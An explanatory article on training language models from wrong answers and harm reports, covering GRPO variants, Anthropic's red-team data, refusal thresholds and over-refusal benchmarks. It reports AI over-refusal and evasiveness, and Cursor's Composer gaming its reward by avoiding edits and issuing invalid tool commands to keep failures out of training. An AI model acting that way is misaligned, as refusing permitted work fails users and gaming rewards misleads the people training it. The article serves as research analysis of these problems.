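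Pass@k at high k shows how varied a model's solutions are. Suppose a rigid model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while a varied model solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight attempts, the rigid model still scores 50% and the varied one scores 99.6%.

The usual training method is GRPO, which scores each answer against the average of its group. For a group of G answers, each with a reward r of 1 or 0, the weight on the update for answer i is

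$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. In a group of eight with one right answer, that answer gets a weight of +2.47 and each wrong one gets −0.35. If seven are right, the single wrong answer gets −2.47.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of a model only on its right answers and another only on its wrong ones. Right answers had a reward of +1 and wrong answers −1, with no group average subtracted. They call training only on wrong answers negative sample reinforcement.

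Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. They trained it on 7,500 problems from the MATH collection, in batches of 1,024 problems with eight answers each. They tested it on separate MATH problems and two American competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, with 256 attempts per problem. The last row of the table shows a compromise that also trains on right answers, at a tenth of the weight.

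| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 | AMC, pass@1 | AMC, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
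| Wrong, plus right at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training on wrong answers alone raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO or PPO did, and left pass@256 unchanged. Training on right answers alone also raised pass@1, but made the model's solutions less varied. With only four attempts per problem on MATH, that model already scored lower than the untrained one (81.6% vs. 83.7%). Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, dropped quickly under right-only training and stayed near its original level under wrong-only training.

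The evidence that training on wrong answers only widened the range of problems the model could solve is weak. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model only matched the untrained one on MATH and AMC, and its 6.6-point lead on AIME amounts to two problems out of 30.

An experiment with Qwen3-4B suggests that penalising wrong answers brings out abilities the model already has. The model can reason at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode off. Wrong-only training raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores with the mode on. Right-only training did not improve the model. Penalising frequent mistakes spreads their probability over the alternatives, which in this case included good ones.

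Zhu and colleagues left out the KL penalty for both one-sided methods because the models did better without it, whereas PMPO's negative-only training of Gemma worked only with a KL weight above 1. One likely reason is that PMPO rejected half of the answers however good the model became, while here the penalties stop once the model no longer makes mistakes. The researchers also used clipping, which limits how far the policy can move on one batch of answers. Even so, performance declined noticeably when wrong-only training ran for hundreds of updates, a problem the compromise version did not have.

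### Why the starting success rate matters

In theory, training only on right answers and training only on wrong answers have the same objective. The probabilities of a right and a wrong answer sum to one, so lowering the probability of a wrong answer raises the probability of a right one by the same amount. The two methods' updates are therefore identical when averaged over every answer the current model could give. They differ in practice because each update uses only a few samples, and the two methods learn from different ones.

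Suppose a model solves a problem by two valid methods, A and B, each half the time. Right-only training reinforces whichever one the model samples. If it samples A, one step of size 1 changes the split to 73:27, so the model is more likely to sample A again. Repeated steps can leave the model with only one method. Wrong-only training makes no update here because neither method is wrong.

When the model nearly always fails, wrong-only training is noisier than right-only training. It penalizes almost every sample, and most of these penalties only move probability from one wrong answer to another. The average squared weight on an answer roughly measures the noise. At a success rate of p, this average is p for right-only training, 1 − p for wrong-only training, and p(1 − p) when training uses both right and wrong answers and subtracts the average success rate.

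| Success rate | Right answers only | Wrong answers only | Both, minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with a success rate of 63% on MATH. At that rate, training on wrong answers only is already the less noisy choice, and the advantage of wrong-only training grew as the model improved. The compromise version, which gives right answers a reward of +0.1 and wrong answers −1, is equivalent to taking steps 10% larger and subtracting 0.91 from a reward of 1 or 0, which suits a model that solves about nine problems in ten.

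### Tests on other models and tasks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested in *Mirage or Method?* whether the result depends on how good the model already is at the task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on mathematics problems or logic puzzles. For comparison, they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and samples new groups to replace them. The scores below are percentages. SynLogic and KOR-Bench are collections of logic tasks.

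| Model and test | Before training | DAPO | Wrong answers only | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |

For Qwen on mathematics, training on only right or only wrong answers produced nearly the full gain. On the logic tasks, wrong-only training produced no gain, while right-only training produced well over half of DAPO's. Wu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works where the model is already proficient. But they count Llama as weak at mathematics, and wrong-only training did slightly better there than right-only. Llama started at 32.5% on MATH500, so it had far more correct answers to build on than it had with the logic puzzles.

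The way these runs weighted answers may have sharpened the contrast. Wu and colleagues removed the right answers from DAPO's update and otherwise kept its settings, which suggests that they also kept its group-relative weights. With such weights and a success rate of p, wrong answers supply a fraction p of the average update and right answers supply the rest. At a success rate of 1%, removing the right answers would then remove 99% of the useful signal. Wrong-only training kept entropy high on the logic tasks, but more varied answers help little when almost all of them are wrong.

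Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found weaker results for wrong-only training in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained three models for 300 steps on a harder set of mathematics problems, again with eight answers per problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model from the original experiment, improved with wrong-only training, but less than with DAPO. Even at 32 attempts per problem, it only matched DAPO. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got worse when trained on only right or only wrong answers, and improved only when trained on both.

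The DeepSeek model was the strongest of the three at mathematics, so its result shows that proficiency is not enough. One possible cause is that Tang and colleagues made about 16 updates on each batch of answers, compared with four in the original experiment. Later updates would then have penalised answers from a slightly outdated policy, and Le Roux and colleagues found that the effect of penalties on old samples can grow uncontrollably. Tang and colleagues also observed that training on wrong answers widened the gap between the probabilities computed by the generation software and those computed by the training software.

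Both teams' results are evidence against discarding right answers, but not against giving them less weight. Tang and colleagues tested the compromise version on all three models, and its average over five benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.2 points higher than DAPO's on each. When they varied the weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones worked best.

### When every sampled answer is wrong

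GRPO makes no update when all the answers in a group are wrong, so the computation used to generate them is wasted. Each reward equals the group's average, which makes the numerator of the formula zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Models often get every answer in a group wrong. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with groups of 16 answers. Nearly 45% of the groups were all wrong early in training, and about 35% still were at the end. For comparison, a model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts on average would get all 16 answers wrong about 44% of the time.

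A fixed penalty of −1 does produce an update from such a group, but the update may not be useful. If the model can never solve the problem, the equal penalties cancel on average and leave only noise. In *NGRPO*, Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025) show a run with fixed penalties that collapsed, as the number of fully solved problems fell sharply and the number of wrong answers surged. They found that training became less stable as the penalty grew relative to the reward for right answers.

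### LENS: larger penalties for confident errors

Likelihood Estimation with Negative Samples (LENS), the method of Feng and colleagues, gives different penalties to different wrong answers. The researchers treat the policy as a classifier that predicts whether an answer is right. Suppose an ideal policy chooses evenly among all right answers to a question. The chance that an answer is right, which is 1 or 0 in mathematics, then equals its probability under the ideal policy divided by D, where D is one over the number of right answers. Fitting the actual policy π to the checker's labels by maximum likelihood gives right answers a weight of 1 and a wrong answer o a weight of

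$$-\,\frac{\pi(o)}{D - \pi(o)}$$

If there is only one right answer, D is 1. A wrong answer that the model gives half the time has a weight of −1, while one it gives 10% of the time has a weight of −0.11.

The practical version uses several approximations. A whole solution has a tiny probability, so Feng and colleagues use the geometric mean of its token probabilities. In an all-wrong group, they set D to twice the highest of these values, then subtract the group's average weight from each weight. If three wrong answers have values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, D is 1.8 and the raw weights are −1, −0.8 and −0.5. After subtracting the average, the weights are −0.23, −0.03 and +0.27.

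The least confident answer thus has a positive weight, so training makes it more likely even though it is wrong. The weight does not reflect any evidence that this answer is closer to the truth. LENS moves the model away from the error it is most confident in and towards less likely attempts, one of which may eventually succeed. Feng and colleagues treat this as a weak signal and give all-wrong groups a quarter of the usual weight.

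On MATH, averaged over two runs, LENS raised Llama's pass@1 from GRPO's 54.1% to 56.6% and its pass@16 from 72.7% to 75.3%. For Qwen2.5-3B, pass@1 rose from 67.1% to 68.6% and pass@16 from 82.7% to 84.4%. Training remained stable for more than 1,000 steps. In a separate test on other training data, the full method improved Llama's pass@1 by 1.8 points over GRPO. Applying it only to all-wrong groups improved pass@1 by 1.3 points, and only to mixed groups by 0.5. These gains come from a single run, but they suggest that all-wrong groups, which GRPO ignores, can be useful.

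### NGRPO: an imaginary right answer

Negative-enhanced Group Relative Policy Optimization (NGRPO), from Nan and colleagues, adds one imaginary answer with the maximum reward to every group. This answer has no text and only affects the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight wrong answers, the average rises from 0 to 1/9 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 1/3, so each wrong answer gets a weight of −0.33 instead of zero.

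The imaginary answer also changes the weights in mixed groups. When one of eight answers is right, its weight drops from 2.47 to 1.76, and each wrong answer's weight goes from −0.35 to −0.50. The adjustment is small when most answers are right. Because penalties now outweigh rewards in every group, Nan and colleagues clip wrong answers more tightly than right ones.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and summarised performance from 1 to 256 attempts in one score, the area under the pass@k curve.

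| Training | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.3 | 81.0 |
| DAPO | 30.3 | 83.4 |
| NGRPO without all-wrong groups | 30.5 | 84.4 |
| Full NGRPO | 31.3 | 86.1 |

Including all-wrong groups produced only about a quarter of NGRPO's gain over GRPO on AIME, and a third on AMC. The rest came from the new weights in mixed groups and the clipping. Unlike LENS, NGRPO gives every answer in an all-wrong group the same penalty, so it adds only noise when the model cannot solve the problem. The penalty has to stay small for the same reason. With four imaginary answers instead of one, the AIME score fell to 28.9, barely better than GRPO's.

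### Varied errors as a sign of progress

Wrong answers also differ in how often they recur. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a competition problem whose correct answer is the sum of two radii, 9 and 41. In 32 attempts, Qwen3-8B gave the answer 9 nine times, 41 four times and 0 six times. Each of these answers came from a different misreading of the same two values. For 94% of the problems studied, attempts with the same wrong answer were more likely to share a reasoning error than attempts with different wrong answers.

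Liu and colleagues measured error diversity as the number of distinct wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers. They then trained the model with DAPO and recorded which problems it solved more often afterwards. The share of such problems rose with error diversity, reaching about 80% in the quarter of problems with the most diverse errors.

Part of this pattern may come from the measure itself. A problem that the model got wrong only once in 32 attempts automatically has the maximum diversity, and it may just be easy. But the same trend appeared among problems that the model got wrong in all 32 attempts, where this explanation doesn't apply. Varied wrong answers suggest that the model is still trying different approaches rather than being stuck on one error.

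Their method, Error Diversity Advantage Shaping (EDAS), gives common errors a larger penalty and rare ones a smaller penalty. For a wrong answer that makes up a fraction p_k of the N wrong answers in its group, the weight changes in proportion to

$$\frac{-\ln p_k - H}{\ln N}$$

where H is the average of −ln p_k over the wrong answers. If six of eight wrong answers are 9 and two are 41, the penalty on each 9 grows by about 5% and the penalty on each 41 shrinks by about 16%. The total penalty stays the same. If every wrong answer is identical, all the penalties grow by 20%.

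Adding EDAS to DAPO raised the average score of Qwen3-8B on seven mathematics benchmarks from 47.8% to 54.1%. Qwen3-4B improved by 1.9 points and its base version by 9.9. On programming tasks, where Liu and colleagues grouped failures by type of error message, the gain was 1.5 points. Before training, Qwen3-8B failed all 32 attempts at each of 64 competition problems. It solved 22 of them at least once after training with DAPO alone and 30 after training with DAPO and EDAS.

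Liu and colleagues recommend combining EDAS with DAPO's practice of discarding all-wrong groups, so EDAS does not replace LENS or NGRPO. LENS and EDAS share the idea that a model should move away from its habitual mistakes first. LENS identifies these mistakes by the probability of the text, and EDAS by how often the same final answer appears.

### Penalties on nearly correct answers

A solution with nine correct steps and an error in the tenth counts as wrong, and GRPO penalises every token in it equally. The correct steps may also appear in correct solutions to the same problem, which the model then becomes less likely to produce.

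Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this damage one problem at a time in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. Using three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, they sampled eight answers to each problem and kept only the problems with both right and wrong answers. For each remaining problem, they made one GRPO update to the original model and measured how the log-probability of the right answers changed.

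The update rewarded right answers, but it made them only slightly more likely for some problems and less likely for others. When Deng and colleagues removed the penalties on wrong answers, the likelihood of many of these right answers rose several times as much. The worst cases included wrong answers that were nearly correct and correct answers that the checker had rejected because of their unexpected format. GRPO can penalize a formatting error especially heavily. If seven of eight answers pass, the one that fails has a weight of −2.47, seven times the size of each passing answer's weight.

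Removing all the penalties lowered the average performance of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 1.3% compared with GRPO. Deng and colleagues' method, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), instead weakens the penalties on selected tokens. It compares the model's internal representations at each position in a wrong answer with those in the group's right answers, and uses the similarity to estimate which penalties would most harm the right answers. The selected tokens often matched key reasoning steps in the right answers. NTHR improved results on mathematics benchmarks for models of up to 3 billion parameters.

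NTHR uses the right answers in a group to identify which parts of a failed attempt to keep. An all-wrong group has no right answers, so NTHR can't protect the sound steps in it. Penalising such a group may therefore penalise the model for sound early steps in a solution it has never managed to finish.

Tang and colleagues also adjust penalties token by token. Early in training, they increase the penalty on the highest-probability tokens in a wrong answer. They report that this keeps the model exploring. Removing the extra penalty lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 53.2% to 50.8%. Some of those high-probability tokens could belong to the sound steps that NTHR protects, and neither paper compares the two approaches.

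### Exact checkers and user complaints

Negative sample reinforcement trains the model only on wrong answers, but it still depends on the checker to identify the right ones. Because the checker tests every answer, an answer without a penalty is known to be right, whereas an answer that drew no complaint may still be wrong.

Suppose users report each wrong answer with probability f_w and each right answer with probability f_r, and each report carries a penalty of −1. The average update is then f_w − f_r times the update from an exact checker. If users report one in 50 wrong answers and no right ones, the average update is 2% as large as the checker's. If they also report one in 100 right answers, it drops to 1%, and if they report right and wrong answers at the same rate, it is zero.

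Developers can train a reward model on complaints and have it score every answer. But Zhu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often subtracts the average score of a batch, so whether an answer counts as good or bad depends on how strong the other answers are. With a binary checker, however, a right answer never gets a negative weight.

However, a checker's labels are narrower than a user's judgment. The final answer can be right even when the reasoning is poor or missing. When Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on its right answers, the model learned to guess the result without showing any working. A user who wanted an explanation could have complained, but the checker accepted every correct guess.

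## Anthropic's 2022 red-team data: when people only report harm

A program that checks mathematics answers identifies the right ones as well as the wrong ones. People who search for harmful answers report only the harmful ones, and Anthropic's early assistants show what a model can learn from those reports.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For both, crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model, saw two replies at each turn and chose one to continue the conversation. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with ordinary work and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other task, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as advice on robbing a bank, and chose the more harmful reply. The core dataset had 44,000 helpfulness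 comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons.

Each red-team comparison still produced a pair, because training treated the reply the worker did not choose as the better one. But that reply only had to be less harmful than the other, so it was not necessarily good.

The conversations also continued from the more harmful reply, so they tended to get worse with each turn. Bai and colleagues chose this design to explore the model's weaknesses fully, but concluded that the data "only tells models what *not* to do", because after the opening turn it contained no examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request.

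### Evasive assistants

Many early assistants gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues attribute this to harmlessness being an easier task than helpfulness. To score well on red-team prompts, a model only has to recognise a harmful request and reply "I can't answer that". Being helpful requires a different answer each time. During training, the policy's harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range found in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well inside their range. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. More red-team data of the same kind would not have helped much, because there is little left to improve if a refusal is the least harmful reply.

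Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. This reweighting can make refusals less common without teaching the model a better way to handle harmful requests. To teach that, Bai and colleagues proposed having workers choose the best reply instead of the worst. A model might then learn to explain its objections and even talk the user out of a harmful plan, as a hostage negotiator would. An early trial of a similar task had gone badly because workers found it confusing to provoke harm while picking the least harmful reply.

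### Constitutional AI

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, got the missing replies from a model instead of workers. They gave red-team prompts to an assistant trained only to be helpful, which often answered harmfully. They then told it to criticise its answer using a principle drawn at random from a written list of 16, and to rewrite the answer. In one example, the assistant first names an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The rewritten answer advises against breaking in because it invades the neighbour's privacy and may be a crime.

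The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones. In a second stage, a model chose between pairs of answers to harmful prompts according to one of the principles. This produced 182,831 comparisons, which replaced human judgments of harm. People made another 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. The researchers then trained a reward model on both sets and used it to guide reinforcement learning.

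Bai and colleagues report that the resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive", and crowdworkers rated it more harmless than assistants trained on human harm labels. However, the workers were following new instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which counted against the older type of assistant.

The new method used sixteen principles and a capable model to supply much of what the red-team data lacked, but a policy could still over-optimise the resulting reward model. With too much training, the assistant became harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts, or added its own stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its responses. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

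### When refusing pays

A short calculation shows why feedback about harm favours refusal. Suppose an answer has probability p of being acceptable. An acceptable answer earns a reward a, a flagged answer costs b, and a refusal earns 0. The expected reward for answering is pa − (1 − p)b, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If the reward for an acceptable answer (a) equals the penalty for a flagged one (b), answering has a higher expected score than refusing when the answer is more likely than not to be acceptable. If the penalty is nine times the reward, the threshold rises to 90%. When flags are the only feedback, a is zero and the threshold is 100%, so an answer can at best tie with a refusal. This holds even if users rarely report harm. If they flag one bad answer in 50, the expected penalty is 50 times smaller, but the threshold is still 100%.

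The feedback only pushes the model towards refusing, and a KL penalty limits how far it moves. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β), where r is the output's expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 2% of the time, and the expected reward is −0.1 for every answer and 0 for a refusal. With β = 0.1, refusals rise to about 5%. With β = 0.02, they rise to about 75%.

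Complaints about refusals can push it back. If refusing has an expected cost of c, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{b-c}{a+b}$$

With a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0.2, answering scores better than refusing once the chance of an acceptable answer exceeds 80%, even though nobody praises answers. An ordinary thumbs-down button gives some protection against a model learning to refuse everything, since users dislike many refusals, including valid ones. Anthropic's red-team task gave almost none, because a worker looking for the more harmful reply has little reason to choose a refusal.

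### Cursor's accept and reject rewards

The company Cursor used the same threshold deliberately in its code editor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the developers wanted the model to show nothing when a suggestion was unlikely to be useful.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. Under this formula, showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance averages 0.15, while one with a 10% chance averages −0.15. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

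The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model had mostly stopped making suggestions that users would have rejected. It helped that every accepted suggestion provided a positive label, and that the data was close to on-policy, because Cursor could release a new version and collect users' reactions within two hours.

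*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor's developers also accidentally created an incentive to abstain. Part of the reward for Composer, a coding agent, depended on the edits it made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

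A similar problem arose because the developers discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer then began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid commands as negative examples. A model can learn to favor any outcome that escapes the penalty, as it can with refusal, even if nobody intended that outcome as a way to abstain.

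### Over-refusal in newer models

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes over-refusal as rejecting harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. Its example is "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

Refusing more often does not reliably make a model safer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights. It found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it answered harmful ones unsafely. The table shows results for five of the models on OR-Bench, a benchmark of mostly harmless requests that sound dangerous.

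| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata refused two fifths of the harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did well on both measures, so a model can give few unsafe answers without refusing many harmless requests. Some mistaken refusals seem to be reactions to particular words. For instance, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who said they were proud to be Jewish.

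In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) examined refusals in biology with 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The task was the same within each set, but the target was first an ordinary human protein (benign), then one from a dangerous microbe (borderline), then a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism (dual-use). They sent each request five times to 19 models in May 2026. The last column below is the refusal rate on dual-use requests minus the rate on benign ones, a measure of how well the model distinguished between them.

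| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100.0% | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 23.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5 |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, refusals of benign requests more than doubled. Refusals of dual-use requests were already at 100% and could not rise. A perfect difference of 100 between the two refusal rates may not be the right goal, because the dual-use requests were framed as legitimate research.

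These figures describe each company's whole service, which may include filters separate from the model. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the Claude refusals cited safety policy, and they consider this more consistent with a filter and a few standard messages than with case-by-case reasoning by the model. The results are therefore weak evidence about how training on harm reports affects a model.

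Anthropic's reports on later models are mixed. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 is among the recent models that least often refuse benign requests. It also says that, on a set of cybersecurity tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. For Claude Fable 5.1, which has stronger hacking abilities, Anthropic chose filters with a wide safety margin and accepted that they would block some benign uses. In terms of the threshold, a more capable model raises b, the damage done by a harmful answer, so refusing is the better choice even when the request is more likely to be legitimate.

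### Safe completions

OpenAI responded to over-refusal by changing what training rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that teaching a model when to refuse makes it judge the user's apparent intent instead of the content of its own answer. In their example, OpenAI's o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It fully answered the one phrased as a dry engineering problem and refused the blunter one.

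Under their method, one reward model scores how well an answer complies with the safety policy (s) and another scores how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A dangerous answer with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because h is low. A refusal that gives reasons and suggests safe alternatives can get much more, since the helpfulness score also counts indirect help. The helpfulness score provides the information about good responses that Anthropic's red-team data lacked.

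A weakness of the product is that an unsafe answer gets a reward of zero instead of a negative one. Suppose a full answer has h = 1 and is completely safe with probability p and completely unsafe otherwise. Its expected reward is p. If the best alternative is a bare refusal with a reward of 0.1, the full answer has the higher expected reward whenever p is above 10%. If the model can write a safe alternative with a reward of 0.5, the threshold rises to 50%. The reward therefore does little to discourage risky answers unless the model can write a useful safe alternative.

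Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. External reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%; the rest were ties. Automatic grading, however, showed a small drop in safety on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing, which would fit the weakness in the formula. The researchers think the additional failures were probably mild.

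OpenAI used the method in GPT-5. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, although the two models differ in many other ways. The method has not eliminated over-refusal in OpenAI's products. The later GPT-5.5 refused more than half of RefusalBench's benign requests, though the benchmark can't show whether the model's training or a separate filter was responsible.

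### Are prohibitions easier to learn than preferences?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* makes the general case for learning from what people reject. It argues that preferences can't be fully specified, because the best level of detail, tone or caution depends on the user and on the answer's other qualities. It describes prohibitions, by contrast, as separate, finite in number and checkable one at a time. For example, a reader can check whether a response contradicts itself. Each new prohibition removes some responses and never restores any, so the responses that remain after enough prohibitions should be roughly acceptable.

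The main difficulty for this argument is refusal. "I can't help with that" contains no malware, invented citations or private data, so it violates no prohibition of this kind. But a trained model applies prohibitions imperfectly, so it also suppresses some useful answers. Adding prohibitions can therefore narrow the set of responses, as the argument predicts, but towards refusal. Suppose a model gives good answers 80% of the time, harmful answers 10% and refusals 10%. Removing only the harmful answers would raise the share of refusals to 11%. If training adds 20 prohibitions, and each also suppresses 5% of the remaining good answers by mistake, refusals reach 26%. With 50 such prohibitions, they reach 62%.

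If a developer adds a rule against unnecessary refusals, applying it requires judgment about the request, the user and the likely uses of an answer. Prohibitions were supposed to avoid the need for that kind of judgment. The new rule can also conflict with a rule against dangerous detail.

Harm is also not always easy to check. The test in OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing is whether a response would meaningfully lower the barrier to a harmful act, which is a matter of degree. When Al Hasan and Biswas compared two language models as judges, the judges' measurements of over-refusal agreed closely, but their judgments of unsafe answers varied substantially. If prohibitions were easier to check, the judges should have disagreed more about over-refusal.

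*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* treats Constitutional AI as a model for its approach, arguing that the principles are mostly about what to avoid. But one principle is to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give, and training also used the 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues also found that using more principles did not noticeably improve the harmlessness scores of the rewritten answers, which gives little support to the idea that adding prohibitions brings a model steadily closer to good behaviour.

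The argument fits mathematics better. A program can check the answer, and training only on wrong answers worked well for some models that were already proficient. But a refusal also fails the check, so c equals b in the formula, the threshold is zero, and the model gains nothing by declining to answer. Harm reports don't penalize refusals in this way, so success in mathematics is a poor guide to safety training.

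*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive feedback, and proposes teaching safety and accuracy through prohibitions and using preferences for the rest. Anthropic's 2022 data was divided similarly, with one set of comparisons about harm and another about helpfulness, and the assistant became evasive on requests where both mattered. Safe-completion training instead scores every response to a sensitive request on both harm and helpfulness.

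### Passwords seen only as bad examples

A harm report usually includes the harmful text, so training against it exposes the model to that text. In 2023 the researcher Fabien Roger tested whether a model could later reproduce material that it had seen only as something to avoid. He used made-up passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn from a set of 26, so a blind guess at any token is right 3.8% of the time. The main model was Pythia-160M, a small language model with 160 million parameters. Training had three phases:

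1. Roger trained the model to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. He used DPO to make it prefer random passwords to a fixed list of 2,560 rejected ones, each of which appeared 60 times. The model memorised the rejected passwords and gave them extremely low probabilities.
3. He trained it to write 95% of the rejected passwords after the word "reverse", while continuing the earlier training.

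Roger tested the model on the remaining 5% of the rejected passwords, which no phase had rewarded it for writing. After the word "reverse", the model gave their tokens a probability of about 4.3%, which is 13% higher than the 3.8% expected from blind guessing. The effect was statistically significant over eight runs. Roger measured it at the most favourable point of the last phase, but random passwords measured the same way showed no such increase.

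No one could have extracted a password from this model. A 13% increase in each token's probability makes a whole password about seven times as likely, but its probability is still only about one in 6 × 10²¹. Roger also had to freeze half of the network during the DPO phase to get the effect, which appeared in only some of the models he tried. The experiment shows that knowledge can pass from penalised text into what a model writes, but not that this happens in ordinary training.

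The danger is greatest when a report contains information the model has not already learned. If a model repeats a private address from its pretraining data, penalising that answer teaches it little new. But a report may include a password that the user pasted into the conversation, or an agent's successful exploit of an unknown software flaw, which was the case that worried Roger. Someone who can see the model's token probabilities might recover such a secret by looking for unusually unlikely tokens. Developers can reduce the risk by replacing sensitive details with placeholders before training on the reports.

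## Meta AI's heart reactions: counting silence as disapproval

In 2025 Meta described a chatbot trained partly on a log in which 99.9% of the labels were negative. Most of those labels meant only that a user had not clicked on a heart. Few of these users had complained, unlike people who file harm reports.

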